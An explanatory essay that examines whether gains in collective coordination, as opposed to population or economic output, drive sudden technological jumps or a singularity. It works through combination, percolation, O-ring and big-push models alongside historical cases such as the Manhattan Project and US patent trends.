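# Does Growth in Collective Coordination Cause Sudden Jumps in Technology?

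## What does it mean to say that coordination drives jumps in technology?

The coordination hypothesis is that major technological breakthroughs become more likely as the stock of knowledge available to inventors grows together with the ability of skilled people to divide a problem among themselves, share what they find and combine their work into one result. The strong form of the hypothesis also covers sudden leaps, up to a technological singularity, a period in which technology changes too fast for earlier trends to describe. The main rival explanation is that breakthroughs come from larger populations and richer economies, because more people have more ideas and richer economies pay for more research.

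No single paper sets out the hypothesis in full. Its parts come from growth economics, the study of cultural evolution and innovation, and forecasting about AI. The closest early statement is Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), which argues that technology connects people, that connected people develop institutions which reduce conflict and wasted effort, and that better institutions speed up further invention. Heylighen noted that extrapolating this loop leads to a singularity around 2040, but he put little weight on the date. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives a recent version, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as writing, law and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. Both are broad essays, and neither measures coordination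 against a rival cause.

The atomic bomb shows why the idea is appealing and why it is hard to test. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Less than seven years later, the Manhattan Project, an American wartime programme that brought together physicists, chemists, engineers and factory workers, had produced a working weapon. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies from a group that researches the future of AI, equates the gain in energy per weight of explosive to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. Coordination plainly contributed, but the project could not have begun before the discovery of fission, and the country that organised it had the largest economy in the world.

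### Coordination, and what it is not

Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* defines coordination as managing dependencies among activities. In an example from P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory*, one engineer designs a car's engine, another designs its body, and the two designs have to fit together. In research, coordination is the ability of many skilled people (or machines) to divide work, share results and combine them.

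Accumulated knowledge is the stock of techniques, designs and findings available for making new ones. Economic output is the total value of the goods and services that a country or the world produces. Research inputs are the resources used to search for new ideas, such as working hours, laboratories, money and computing power. A breakthrough is a major advance, so any count of breakthroughs depends on what the person counting judges to be major.

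Growth models often merge research inputs into one quantity. For example, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines computing power and thinking work into a single "effective research effort". In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that such models leave out "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let more research work go on usefully at the same time. In his view, effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the raw inputs.

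His argument also shows why coordination differs from both population and wealth. If an economy doubles all the workers, machines and land it uses to make ordinary goods, it can make at least twice as many by doing everything twice. If a research effort is doubled in the same way, the second team may write the same paper as the first, which adds almost nothing. Trammell's other example is a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools will double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them in turn. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them run many tests at once.

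Coordination also differs from communication. When Heylighen wrote, the internet already let a discovery reach the whole world within days. He thought the discovery was more likely to be lost among less relevant material, because the network had grown too fast for rules and institutions to keep up. People can also coordinate with little direct communication. Most contributors to a Wikipedia article never exchange a word and instead coordinate through the changes each makes to the shared page.

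Coordination can also improve with few added resources and no new people. Heylighen's example is a priority rule at a narrow crossing, which lets the same cars use the same road with less delay. In a theoretical model of AI agents, *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) similarly finds that an operator can bring about group-wide coordination by improving routing and message protocols, without changing any agent.

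*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the collective intelligence of AI systems may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, subject to the available computing power. In practice, a group that gains members, contact or resources usually gains the other two as well, so separating their effects requires cases in which only one changed.

### Three kinds of jump

Writers use "jump" for at least three kinds of event. The narrowest is a discontinuity on one technical measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 adds 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.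 AI Impacts records discontinuities of more than ten years, treats those of a hundred years or more as large, and calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Progress that only catches up with the old trend does not count, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once gives a discontinuity of zero.

The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the metric and on the curve fitted to earlier data. The atomic bomb was a huge leap in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in energy per dollar, though it acknowledges that its evidence is weak. The *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes had been growing by a constant percentage each year, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if that percentage had been rising.

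Progress can speed up without a discontinuity. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the yearly increase in the land speed record grew from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it treated all the records as one linear trend.

The second kind of jump concerns the whole economy. A growth mode is a long period in which world output doubles at a roughly steady pace. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three modes (hunting, farming and industry) to two million years of estimated world output, with each mode about a hundred times faster than the one before. He inferred, weakly by his own account, that another might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. Whether the Industrial Revolution was a change of mode is open to dispute. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*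 points out that continuous acceleration could also explain the record. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, plots world output on logarithmic scales, with time counted back from 2050. A straight line fits the data so well that the farming and industrial revolutions look like gentle ripples.

The third is a mathematical singularity, the finite date at which a growth curve becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation

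dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the level of technology (in his case, AI capability), k is a constant and r sets how strongly the level feeds back into growth. If r equals 1, A grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a definite date. With r equal to 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last: 100 years, then 50, then 25, so that infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; the curve is a good description for a while and then something stops it. He also shows that some growth is faster than exponential and yet never reaches a singularity.

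Outside mathematics, people use "singularity" more loosely. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity as "a fundamental discontinuity in human history", and *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) traces the metaphor to black holes. This can be confusing, because a hyperbolic curve has no break. Someone who had identified the curve correctly could follow it almost to the end without recording a discontinuity.

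### A small model of breakthroughs

The basic hypothesis fits in one line. The formula below is an illustration made up for this text, not a published model:

h = a × K × C

Here h is the breakthrough rate, the expected number of breakthroughs per year. K is accumulated knowledge, C is coordination, and a is a constant that converts the two into a rate. Combination models, in which inventors make new things out of existing ones, supply one reason for putting K in the formula. If breakthroughs arrive at random and independently, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−hT). Starting from one breakthrough a century, and doubling both K and C each time, the model gives these figures:

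| Knowledge (K) | Coordination (C) | Breakthroughs per century | Average wait | Chance of at least one in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 years | about 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 25 years | about 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | about 6 years | about 80% |

If knowledge had quadrupled while coordination stayed the same, the chance in a decade would have reached only 33%. When two moderate trends multiply each other, a rare event can become likely within a few doublings.

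However, the formula doesn't make any breakthrough larger. Suppose each one raises some measure by 10 units. Progress goes from 10 units a century to 160 because breakthroughs come more often. On a graph, the steps get closer and closer together, but each is still 10 units high.

Such a staircase can produce small discontinuities. If steps come once a century on average, a step that comes after only 25 years brings 100 years of progress in 25, a discontinuity of 75 years. Waits that short would happen about 22% of the time by chance, even with no change in h. But however early an ordinary step comes, it can't put the measure further ahead than the average wait between steps, which here is a century. A leap of 7,000 years takes a much bigger step. The hypothesis therefore needs another mechanism to explain jumps, such as a threshold at which a small gain in coordination first makes a whole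 project workable.

### What population and output models put in place of coordination

Several well-known models have almost the same form as h = aKC, but with another quantity in place of C. Heylighen, who gave the closest early statement of the coordination hypothesis, borrowed an equation in which technology grows in proportion to existing technology multiplied by the number of people. The quantitative part of his argument therefore rests on a population model. Michael Kremer's model of long-run growth also ties the pace of invention to population.

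Many recent models of AI research start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, δ is their individual productivity, and β reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Coordination enters only through λ, which accounts for the loss from duplicated and badly coordinated work. If λ is one half, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by about 41%. Better organisation should raise λ or δ over time, but both are constants in the equation.

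Output can play the same role. In Roodman's model, the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output, and his preferred estimate implies that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, apart from random shocks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop in which higher output funds further research.

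These models assume coordination. Roodman recounts that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues pointed out in 1960 that exponential growth requires no contact between people, since two separate populations growing at 1% a year still grow at 1% when joined. Growth that speeds up with size requires people to affect one another, for instance by copying inventions. The models then use population as a proxy for the number of useful interactions, which assumes that interactions keep pace with population. A good fit to long-run data cannot test that assumption, because anything that rose along with population would fit about as well.

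### Four claims to test

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

1. **Coordination speeds up progress.** The best evidence would come from cases in which the organisation of research changed while the people, the money and the existing knowledge stayed much the same. Trammell proposes an experiment of this sort: give larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined research problem, measure progress over a fixed period, and see whether better coordination tools raise the number of agents that can work without duplicating each other. If well-organised groups did no better than the same number of people working apart, the claim would fail.

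2. **It does so more than proportionally.** In h = aKC, doubling C alone exactly doubles the breakthrough rate. A stronger effect would have to come from coordination itself (C squared, say) or from feedback, as new breakthroughs add to K and so bring on more. Diminishing returns to better organisation would count against the claim, unless feedback made up the difference. There is also a problem of measurement: coordination has no agreed unit, so "doubling" it means something only relative to a particular index, such as the number of researchers who can usefully work at once.

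3. **It causes jumps and not just smooth acceleration.** Support would take the form of robust discontinuities that follow a change in organisation, without a matching surge in staff or spending. Steady acceleration after such a change would support the first claim but not this one, however fast it was. Discontinuities that came from lone inventors, or from a lucky physical discovery, would point to another cause.

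4. **It explains advances better than output does.** This calls for cases in which coordination and wealth part ways: poor but well-connected communities of inventors, or rich countries whose researchers lose contact with one another. If breakthroughs follow the money in such cases, the claim is wrong. Researchers also need a measure of breakthroughs that does not itself depend on output, such as technical records or patents. Anyone who identifies breakthroughs by their effect on economic growth has given output a head start.

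## How does accumulated knowledge make breakthroughs more likely, and when would it lead to a singularity?

Most inventions combine older ones. An aeroplane, for instance, combines a glider with an internal combustion engine. Each new invention can become part of later ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten inventions make 45 possible pairs, while a thousand make 499,500. Combination models, which express this growth in equations, offer the clearest reason to expect breakthroughs to come more often as knowledge accumulates. Under some conditions, their equations produce a singularity.

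### The pairwise model

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, start from the simplest case. N is the number of existing inventions. Any two of them are equally likely to yield a new one, and none ever goes out of date. Since the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of N,

dN/dt = μN²

where μ is a constant that sets how readily pairs turn into inventions. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, μN, which doubles whenever the stock doubles. Integrating the equation from a starting stock N₀ gives

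N(t) = N₀ / (1 − μN₀t)

The bottom of the fraction shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t equals 1/(μN₀). At that date N becomes infinite.

Suppose there are 1,000 inventions at the start and the stock grows at first by 1% a year, so that μN₀ is 0.01. The singularity then falls in year 100:

| Year | Stock of inventions | Growth rate | New inventions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
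| 50 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| 75 | 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| 87.5 | 8,000 | 8% | 640 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If one invention in a thousand is a breakthrough, the average wait for one falls from a century to 25 years and then to about six years as knowledge doubles twice. The earlier formula, h = aKC, gave the same waits when knowledge and coordination both doubled each time. In the pairwise model, doubling knowledge alone is enough because the stock of knowledge appears twice in the equation, once for each member of the pair.

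The result depends on μ staying constant. By year 87.5 there are 64 times as many pairs as at the start, and the model assumes the same share of them still turns into inventions each year. Solé and colleagues therefore also consider a looser version, in which N is raised to the power 1 + z, where z ranges from 0 (exponential growth) to 1 (every pair counts).

### What happens when old inventions lose their use

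Few engineers now build on the sundial or the telegraph. To allow for this, Solé and colleagues add two things to the model: k, the number of inventions that go into a new one, and a rule for how an invention's usefulness falls with age. They measure age by the number of newer inventions, not in years.

In one version, usefulness falls as a power law with exponent γ. The decline is steep at first and then very slow, so that even ancient inventions keep a little value. Adding up what remains useful across the whole stock gives a total that grows as N^(1−γ). Since each new invention needs k parts, the equation becomes

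dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

As before, a singularity requires an exponent greater than 1, which means

k > 1/(1−γ)

More complex inventions can make up for faster ageing. If nothing ages (γ = 0), pairs are enough for a singularity. If γ is one half, pairs give only exponential growth, but combinations of three still lead to a singularity. If γ is three quarters, a singularity requires combinations of five.

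In the other version, an invention's usefulness falls exponentially, by a fixed proportion each time a newer one appears. The stock of useful inventions then stops growing, because each new invention makes an older one obsolete. A fixed number of useful parts gives a fixed number of combinations, so inventors produce the same number of new inventions every year. The total number of inventions therefore grows linearly, however many parts go into each one, and no singularity occurs. Solé and colleagues call the obsolete inventions a "black hole", since none of them can contribute to new ones.

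At first, this second version looks just like the approach to a singularity. Solé and colleagues plot a case that starts with 5,000 inventions. The curve initially follows a hyperbola that would become infinite after 250 years. In year 213, the oldest invention is still more than 90% as likely to find a new use as the newest. By year 270, its chance of finding one is close to zero, and growth settles at about 200,000 new inventions a year.

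This escape from the singularity depends on how the model measures age. Suppose instead that inventions drop out of use at a steady rate per year, a case that Solé and colleagues do not consider. If T is the average useful life in years, the useful stock U follows

dU/dt = μU² − U/T

Now the useful stock grows to a singularity if μU starts above 1/T, because inventors add to it faster than old inventions fall out of use, and shrinks towards zero if μU starts below 1/T. If combination adds 1% a year at first, inventions have to stay useful for more than a century on average for growth to take off. Old inventions probably fall out of use more often because newer ones replace them than simply because years pass, which favours the version without a singularity.

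### The fit to US patents

Solé and colleagues compared the model with US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They plotted the yearly increase against the total so far and found three regimes:

| Period | Exponent of N | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | about 1 | exponential |
| From then until the 1990s | about 0.5 | slower than exponential |
| 1990 to 2010 | about 2 | hyperbolic |

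The last exponent matters most, and its value is uncertain. The paper's text gives about 2.0, while a figure caption gives 3/2. Either value would lead to a singularity, but only 2 matches the pairwise model.

Solé and colleagues estimated the date of the singularity by fitting a curve to the patents filed since 1980. They tried different years for the singularity, and 2027 fitted best. That is close enough that we can now check the prediction. On the fitted curve, the total number of patents would grow about twelvefold between 2010 and 2026, and the number filed each year would grow about 200-fold. Patenting in the United States has grown far less than that.

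The method was fragile. Solé and colleagues acknowledged that deciding which years to include was far from simple, and that changes at the patent office had affected the counts. When they published a peer-reviewed version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (2016), they kept the equations but left out the three regimes, the fit and the date. They also wrote that the model "does not intend to reproduce" the patent series.

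The middle regime is hard to explain with any model in which only the stock of knowledge matters. American inventors had far more to combine in 1950 than in 1850, yet the growth rate of patents was falling as the stock rose. Something other than the stock must have changed. Solé and colleagues mention the two world wars and the Great Depression. Changes in how inventors worked together could also have contributed, but patent totals cannot separate these causes.

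A patent count also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as the transistor, and more combinations of existing technologies need not mean more breakthroughs. In an earlier analysis of US patents cited by Solé and colleagues, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues found that inventors kept combining existing technological capabilities in new ways while new capabilities appeared more slowly.

Technological performance doesn't generally grow hyperbolically either. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that it usually improves exponentially, by 3% to 65% a year depending on the technology. Their model also treats invention as combining existing ideas, but it produces exponential growth. Designers have to fit each new idea into a working product, and progress is slower where changing one component disturbs many others. Combining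 ideas can therefore drive steady progress without causing a singularity.

### When ideas outrun the capacity to test them

A stock of 10,000 inventions contains about 50 million pairs, but someone has to pick out the promising ones, build them and find out which work. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compared invention to the work of an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to produce better ones. The station can always think of more crosses, but it has to raise and test the plants. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

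If a country's laboratories can test 1,000 pairs a year and 1% of the pairs work, they will produce ten inventions a year whether the stock of inventions offers 5,000 untested pairs or 50 million, so growth is linear. If their capacity grows in proportion to the stock, growth is exponential. To stay on the pairwise curve, they would have to test four times as many pairs every time the stock doubled. So μ stays constant only if the capacity to test ideas grows with the square of the number of inventions.

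A richer economy could expand that capacity by paying for more testing, as the output explanation would predict. Better coordination could also expand it by helping the same people avoid duplicate tests and learn about parts they had never heard of, so that they could work through more distinct ideas on the same budget. Weitzman's argument is compatible with both causes. But it weakens the claim that knowledge alone will cause an explosion, since beyond some point extra knowledge only adds to the number of untested ideas.

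### The Industrial Revolution as a combinatorial explosion

If there is no such queue, a long quiet period is followed by a sudden burst of new ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on combinatorial growth, works through an example in which 1% of all pairs of ideas prove useful. Growth looks roughly exponential for five periods. From the sixth, each period adds so many ideas that the total from all earlier periods is negligible by comparison. The essay notes that Weitzman remarked in passing that this pattern fits the history of innovation well.

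The economist Roger Koppl, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and their colleagues developed the idea into an explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, write M for the number of distinct types of goods in the economy. In each period, people may modify a single good or combine several:

M(next) − M = P × [α₁ × (single goods) + α₂ × (pairs) + α₃ × (threes) + α₄ × (fours)]

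P is the general chance of success, and the α terms reduce that chance for larger combinations. The model includes combinations of up to four goods. One version starts in AD 1 with 50 types of goods, which can form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 groups of four. Doubling the number of goods to 100 multiplies the groups of four by 17, to nearly 4 million. The larger combinations matter little while P is low and goods are few, but eventually they far outweigh the smaller ones.

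To compare the model with history, Koppl and colleagues converted goods into output by multiplying M by a standard formula for capital and labour, with population taken from historical estimates. They then chose the remaining values to make the result follow world output from AD 1 to 2015. Simulated output stays nearly flat for most of that period and then rises sharply, much as real output did.

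They concluded that if the same process of tinkering has gone on since the Stone Age, the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, such as English law, Protestant religion or a new respect for commerce. In their view, a takeoff was certain to happen somewhere, and it was largely an accident that it happened in England. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) extended the work to US patents. They report that the model accounts for the pace of technological change over two millennia, for patent citations and for the growing complexity of tools.

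The match with world output is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2018 version, Koppl and colleagues could choose the starting number of goods, two values that set how quickly the α terms fall, and P. They got an acceptable fit with either 50 or 88 goods in AD 1, so the output record barely constrains the number of goods, which is the theory's central quantity. Both numbers are also far too low to be a literal count of the goods in the Roman world. And because they used actual population figures as an input, part of the rise in simulated output comes directly from those figures.

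Nobody knows the true values of M. ProSocial World (2025) notes in an otherwise favourable account that, without past counts of technologies, it is hard to say how closely the model fits. Paradiso tries to fill this gap in *A reconstruction of the time series of global technology* with a series that starts around 5500 BC and is based on a 1948 list of inventions. The series moves much like world output per person, which gives some support for using output as a stand-in for M, though similar trends are weak evidence of a connection.

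Other models can produce the same curve. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, use a very simple one to account for more than 99% of the variation in world population and output over almost two millennia. Kauffman himself co-wrote *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019), which observes that population growth is one simple explanation for the shape of the output graph. The paper adds that an ordinary process of births and deaths would also produce that shape if the birth rate of new goods had been low for most of history and had then risen over a century or two because of changes in the world economy. The 2018 paper was meant to explain the curve without a special cause of this kind.

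Even if the model is right and a takeoff is inevitable in the long run, coordination could still affect its date, because P may depend on how freely people share what they know. If P had been twice as high throughout, a takeoff that took 2,000 years would have come roughly 1,000 years sooner. Koppl and colleagues accept that social conditions affect P. They retell a Roman story in which an artisan shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed so that the secret cannot lower the value of gold. They also trace the Industrial Revolution to the human habits of tinkering, talking and trading, and suggest that networks of exchange grew along with the variety of goods.

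### The general condition for a singularity

The models so far differ in whether they reach a singularity, and why. Ord's paper on intelligence explosions gives a test that covers them all. He wrote it for AI systems that help build their successors, but the mathematics applies to any quantity that grows by feedback.

For smooth growth, let f(A) be the speed at which A grows once it has reached level A. The time needed for the next small gain is that gain divided by f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

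t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite and f(A) is always positive, there is a singularity at t*. The sum is finite when f(A) = A², as in the pairwise model, but infinite when f(A) is A or A log A, even though growth under A log A is faster than any exponential.

The sum extends to infinity, so no finite data can show whether it converges. Later growth could slow enough to prevent a singularity or speed up enough to create one. Even a perfect fit to US patents from 1980 to 2010 could not have shown that a singularity was coming.

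Real inventions arrive in steps, because somebody has to build and test one version before others can improve on it. For growth in steps, Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

1. **The times between steps add up to a finite total.** Infinitely many steps can then fit into a limited period.
2. **The gains from the steps add up to infinity.** Otherwise the total would level off.

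The earlier example meets both conditions if each doubling counts as a step. The steps take 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, which add up to 100 years. The gains are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, which add up without limit.

A singularity requires both conditions. Suppose the steps take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the sum is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

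If steps have any minimum length, the first condition fails. Suppose the pairwise model again has 1% growth in the first year, but inventors can use each new invention only from the year after it appears. In year 100, when the smooth curve becomes infinite, the stock is about 30 times its original size. By year 108 it is more than 20 million times its original size, but still finite. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about Koppl and Kauffman's model. The model's solutions effectively diverge in finite time, but strictly speaking they never do, because the model uses discrete time steps.

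A literal singularity in technology is therefore very unlikely, since inventors will always need some time to make and test things. Explosive growth short of that remains possible in principle. Ord's conditions also show that coordination could do more than help people find more combinations in each round. It could also shorten the rounds, though not to zero, for instance if results took a day instead of a year to reach the people who can use them.

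### What the models leave out

Basnet and Magee describe how the Wright brothers had to work out much more than how to add an engine to a glider. The brothers drew on cycling for the idea that a pilot must actively balance the machine. They learned from birds that moving the wing tips could control a roll, and a twisted cardboard box then suggested how to warp the wings. Many rivals did not make the comparison with cycling and so failed even to identify control as the central problem.

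The models also leave out what people want inventions for. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, criticise earlier work on combination for this omission and build a simulation that includes it. They represent a society's technology by one string of ones and zeros and its needs, problems and goals by another. The society gains resources when the strings match, loses them when they don't, and uses them to change either string. In the vast majority of cases, the society exhausts its resources and stops developing. Endless growth is extremely rare and occurs only when technology and needs evolve together. The simulation is abstract, and its results depend on how it sets resource gains and losses. Still, it weakens the claim that tinkering must eventually lead to a takeoff in every society.

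The pairwise model leaves out how inventors depend on other people, which is its largest omission for the coordination hypothesis. In the model, every invention is available to every inventor as soon as it exists. Nobody has to hear about it, learn how it works or find a partner who understands the other invention needed for a combination. A glider builder and an engine builder who never meet are therefore as likely, in the model, to produce an aeroplane as two who share a workshop.

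## How could a gradual gain in coordination produce a sudden jump?

A glider builder and an engine builder who live in different towns can still produce an aeroplane together if a chain of acquaintances connects them. Such a chain is more likely when people have more contacts, and under some conditions a few extra contacts make it much more likely. Researchers have proposed several other ways a small gain in coordination could have a large effect. Some would produce a leap in technology itself, while others would only spread existing technology faster or raise output.

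### Crossing a connection threshold

The simplest model is a random network, in which chance alone decides who has a link with whom. Let c be the average number of links per person. Let S be the share of people in the largest connected group, meaning a group in which everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of links. A person is outside that group only if none of their links leads into it. In a very large population, the probability of that is e^(−cS), so

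S = 1 − e^(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. Among a million people with half a link each on average, for example, the largest group has only a few dozen members. Once c passes 1, a single group takes in more and more of the population:

| Average links per person | Share of people in the largest group | Share of all pairs of people within that group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | close to 0 | close to 0 |
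| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |

The last column matters for combination models because two people can combine what they know only if a chain of links connects them. As the average number of links per person rises from 1 to 1.5, the share of pairs connected this way rises from almost none to about a third. In the formula h = aKC, C would stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

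Almost everyone has more than one acquaintance, but a society can still be below the threshold of one working link per person because most acquaintances don't pass on most technical findings. In Heylighen's example, local news loses details as it passes from a neighbour to his aunt, her friend and a hairdresser, whereas a forwarded email arrives intact. Suppose each person has 20 acquaintances and a finding gets through 4% of those links. Each person then has an average of 0.8 working links, and the finding soon stops spreading. If 7.5% of the links work, the average is 1.5 and the largest connected group holds 58% of the population.

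Even so, the curve is continuous. If the number of working links grew by 1% a year, it would take 41 years to go from 1 to 1.5, so the threshold turns slow growth in contact into a rapid rise over several decades. The threshold is also less sharp in real networks, because a few people with hundreds of correspondents can hold a large group together even where the average number of links is low.

Silverberg and Verspagen, in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, apply the same mathematics to technologies instead of people. Each cell in their grid represents a technology, either workable or impossible, and higher cells perform better. Firms search at random near the best technology now in use. A discovered technology becomes usable only when an unbroken path of discovered cells connects it to existing practice. Sometimes one new discovery completes the path for a whole cluster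 of earlier ones, and the best available performance jumps.

In the journal version, *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005), most innovations are small and a few are very large. Their sizes may follow a power law when the share of workable cells is close to the critical value at which long unbroken paths first appear. Firms that search further from current practice get stuck less often and innovate faster, until the gains level off. But where workable cells are plentiful, searching slightly further can slow progress because firms begin to duplicate one another's research.

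These are real jumps in technology, but better coordination doesn't push the model past its threshold, because the share of workable cells is fixed by nature. Coordination can only widen the search and reduce duplication. *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces*, a follow-up paper, replaces possible and impossible cells with degrees of difficulty and gives successful firms larger research budgets, so firms can cross a gap by spending enough on research.

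### Projects in which every part must work

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses this kind of accident as a model of production. Many people each perform one task, and a mistake in any task can ruin the product. If a project has n steps and each succeeds with probability q, the whole project succeeds with probability qⁿ.

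| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Suppose a project succeeds only if every step does, and the steps succeed or fail independently. Raising each step's chance of success from 90% to 99% raises a five-step project's chance from about 59% to 95%, but a hundred-step project's chance from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three.

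Kremer applied this formula to the skill of individual workers and concluded that wages and output rise steeply with that skill. The formula also applies to coordination, because many failures in a large project happen where one person's work has to fit another's.

Under the formula, the size of project that people can manage grows smoothly as reliability improves. The largest project with at least an even chance of success has 6 steps when each step is 90% reliable, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the manageable size. A jump also requires a gap in what is worth building. If nothing between a 10-step project and a 60-step one is useful, technology stays the same while reliability improves, then advances suddenly when the larger project first succeeds.

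The model also assumes that nobody can repair a mistake. If a team can detect a failed step and retry it once, reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%, with no gain in skill or coordination. Retries take time and money, so a badly organised project with ample funding can match a well-organised one with little.

Not all work is like this. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones distinguishes O-ring jobs from "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Some research is also foolproof. If 100 laboratories screen chemicals for a new drug, 99 can fail without harming the one that succeeds.

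### When cheaper coordination brings only smooth gains

Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often sets a tighter limit. In their model, a team adds specialists until the gain from one more equals the extra cost of coordination. As knowledge grows, specialisation becomes more valuable, so teams grow too.

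In an invented example, a team of n specialists produces a benefit of 10√n, and each member costs 1 unit to coordinate. The best team has 25 members and a net benefit of 25. If the cost per member falls by 10%, the best team has 31 members and a net benefit of about 28. If the cost halves, the best team has 100 members and a net benefit of 50. If that halving takes decades, the net benefit rises steadily over those decades, without a jump.

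The result changes if the project is indivisible. Suppose it produces nothing with fewer than 100 people and is worth 60 units with 100. If coordination costs 0.61 units per person, the total is 61, which is more than the project is worth, so nobody starts. If the cost per person falls by about 3%, to 0.59, the total is 59, so the project goes ahead and the technology goes from nothing to a finished product.

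But the discontinuity comes from the project, and other changes could also trigger it. If customers had become slightly richer and would pay 62, the project would have gone ahead at the old cost. Growth in economic output could therefore have caused the same jump. The net gain is also only 1 at first, since the project is worth 60 and costs 59, so a large jump on a technical measure can be a very small one in value for money, as the atomic bomb may have been.

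### Investments that pay only if others invest too

A factory makes goods more cheaply than a workshop, but only if it sells enough to cover its fixed costs. In a poor country, its customers may have enough money only if other factories employ them. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned this old idea into a formal model in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989). They showed that a country can be trapped without factories, even though they would be profitable if many were built together. This can happen if factories have to pay higher wages than farms or workshops, for example, or if many factories must share the cost of a railway. Extra demand from factory profits isn't enough by itself to create the trap.

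An example with 100 firms shows how this could turn gradual change into a jump. Investing costs each firm 10 units and returns 0.2 units for every firm that invests, including itself. Firms that invest lose money and give up if there are fewer than 50 of them, but if there are more than 50, they profit and the rest join in. The economy therefore has two stable states, one in which no firm invests and one in which all do.

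Better roads, contracts or technical standards can slowly raise the return. At 0.5 units, 20 firms are enough to change the whole economy, and at 1 unit only 10 are. The economy may still not change for years, because no single firm gains by moving first. Then a group of investors, formed by chance or organised by a government, sets off the wider change.

Kremer found a similar trap in education. If employers can't observe skill well, the return to one person's training depends on how many others train. Kremer concludes that otherwise identical nations could settle at different levels of skill (quoted in DeLong 2018, *Should-Read*).

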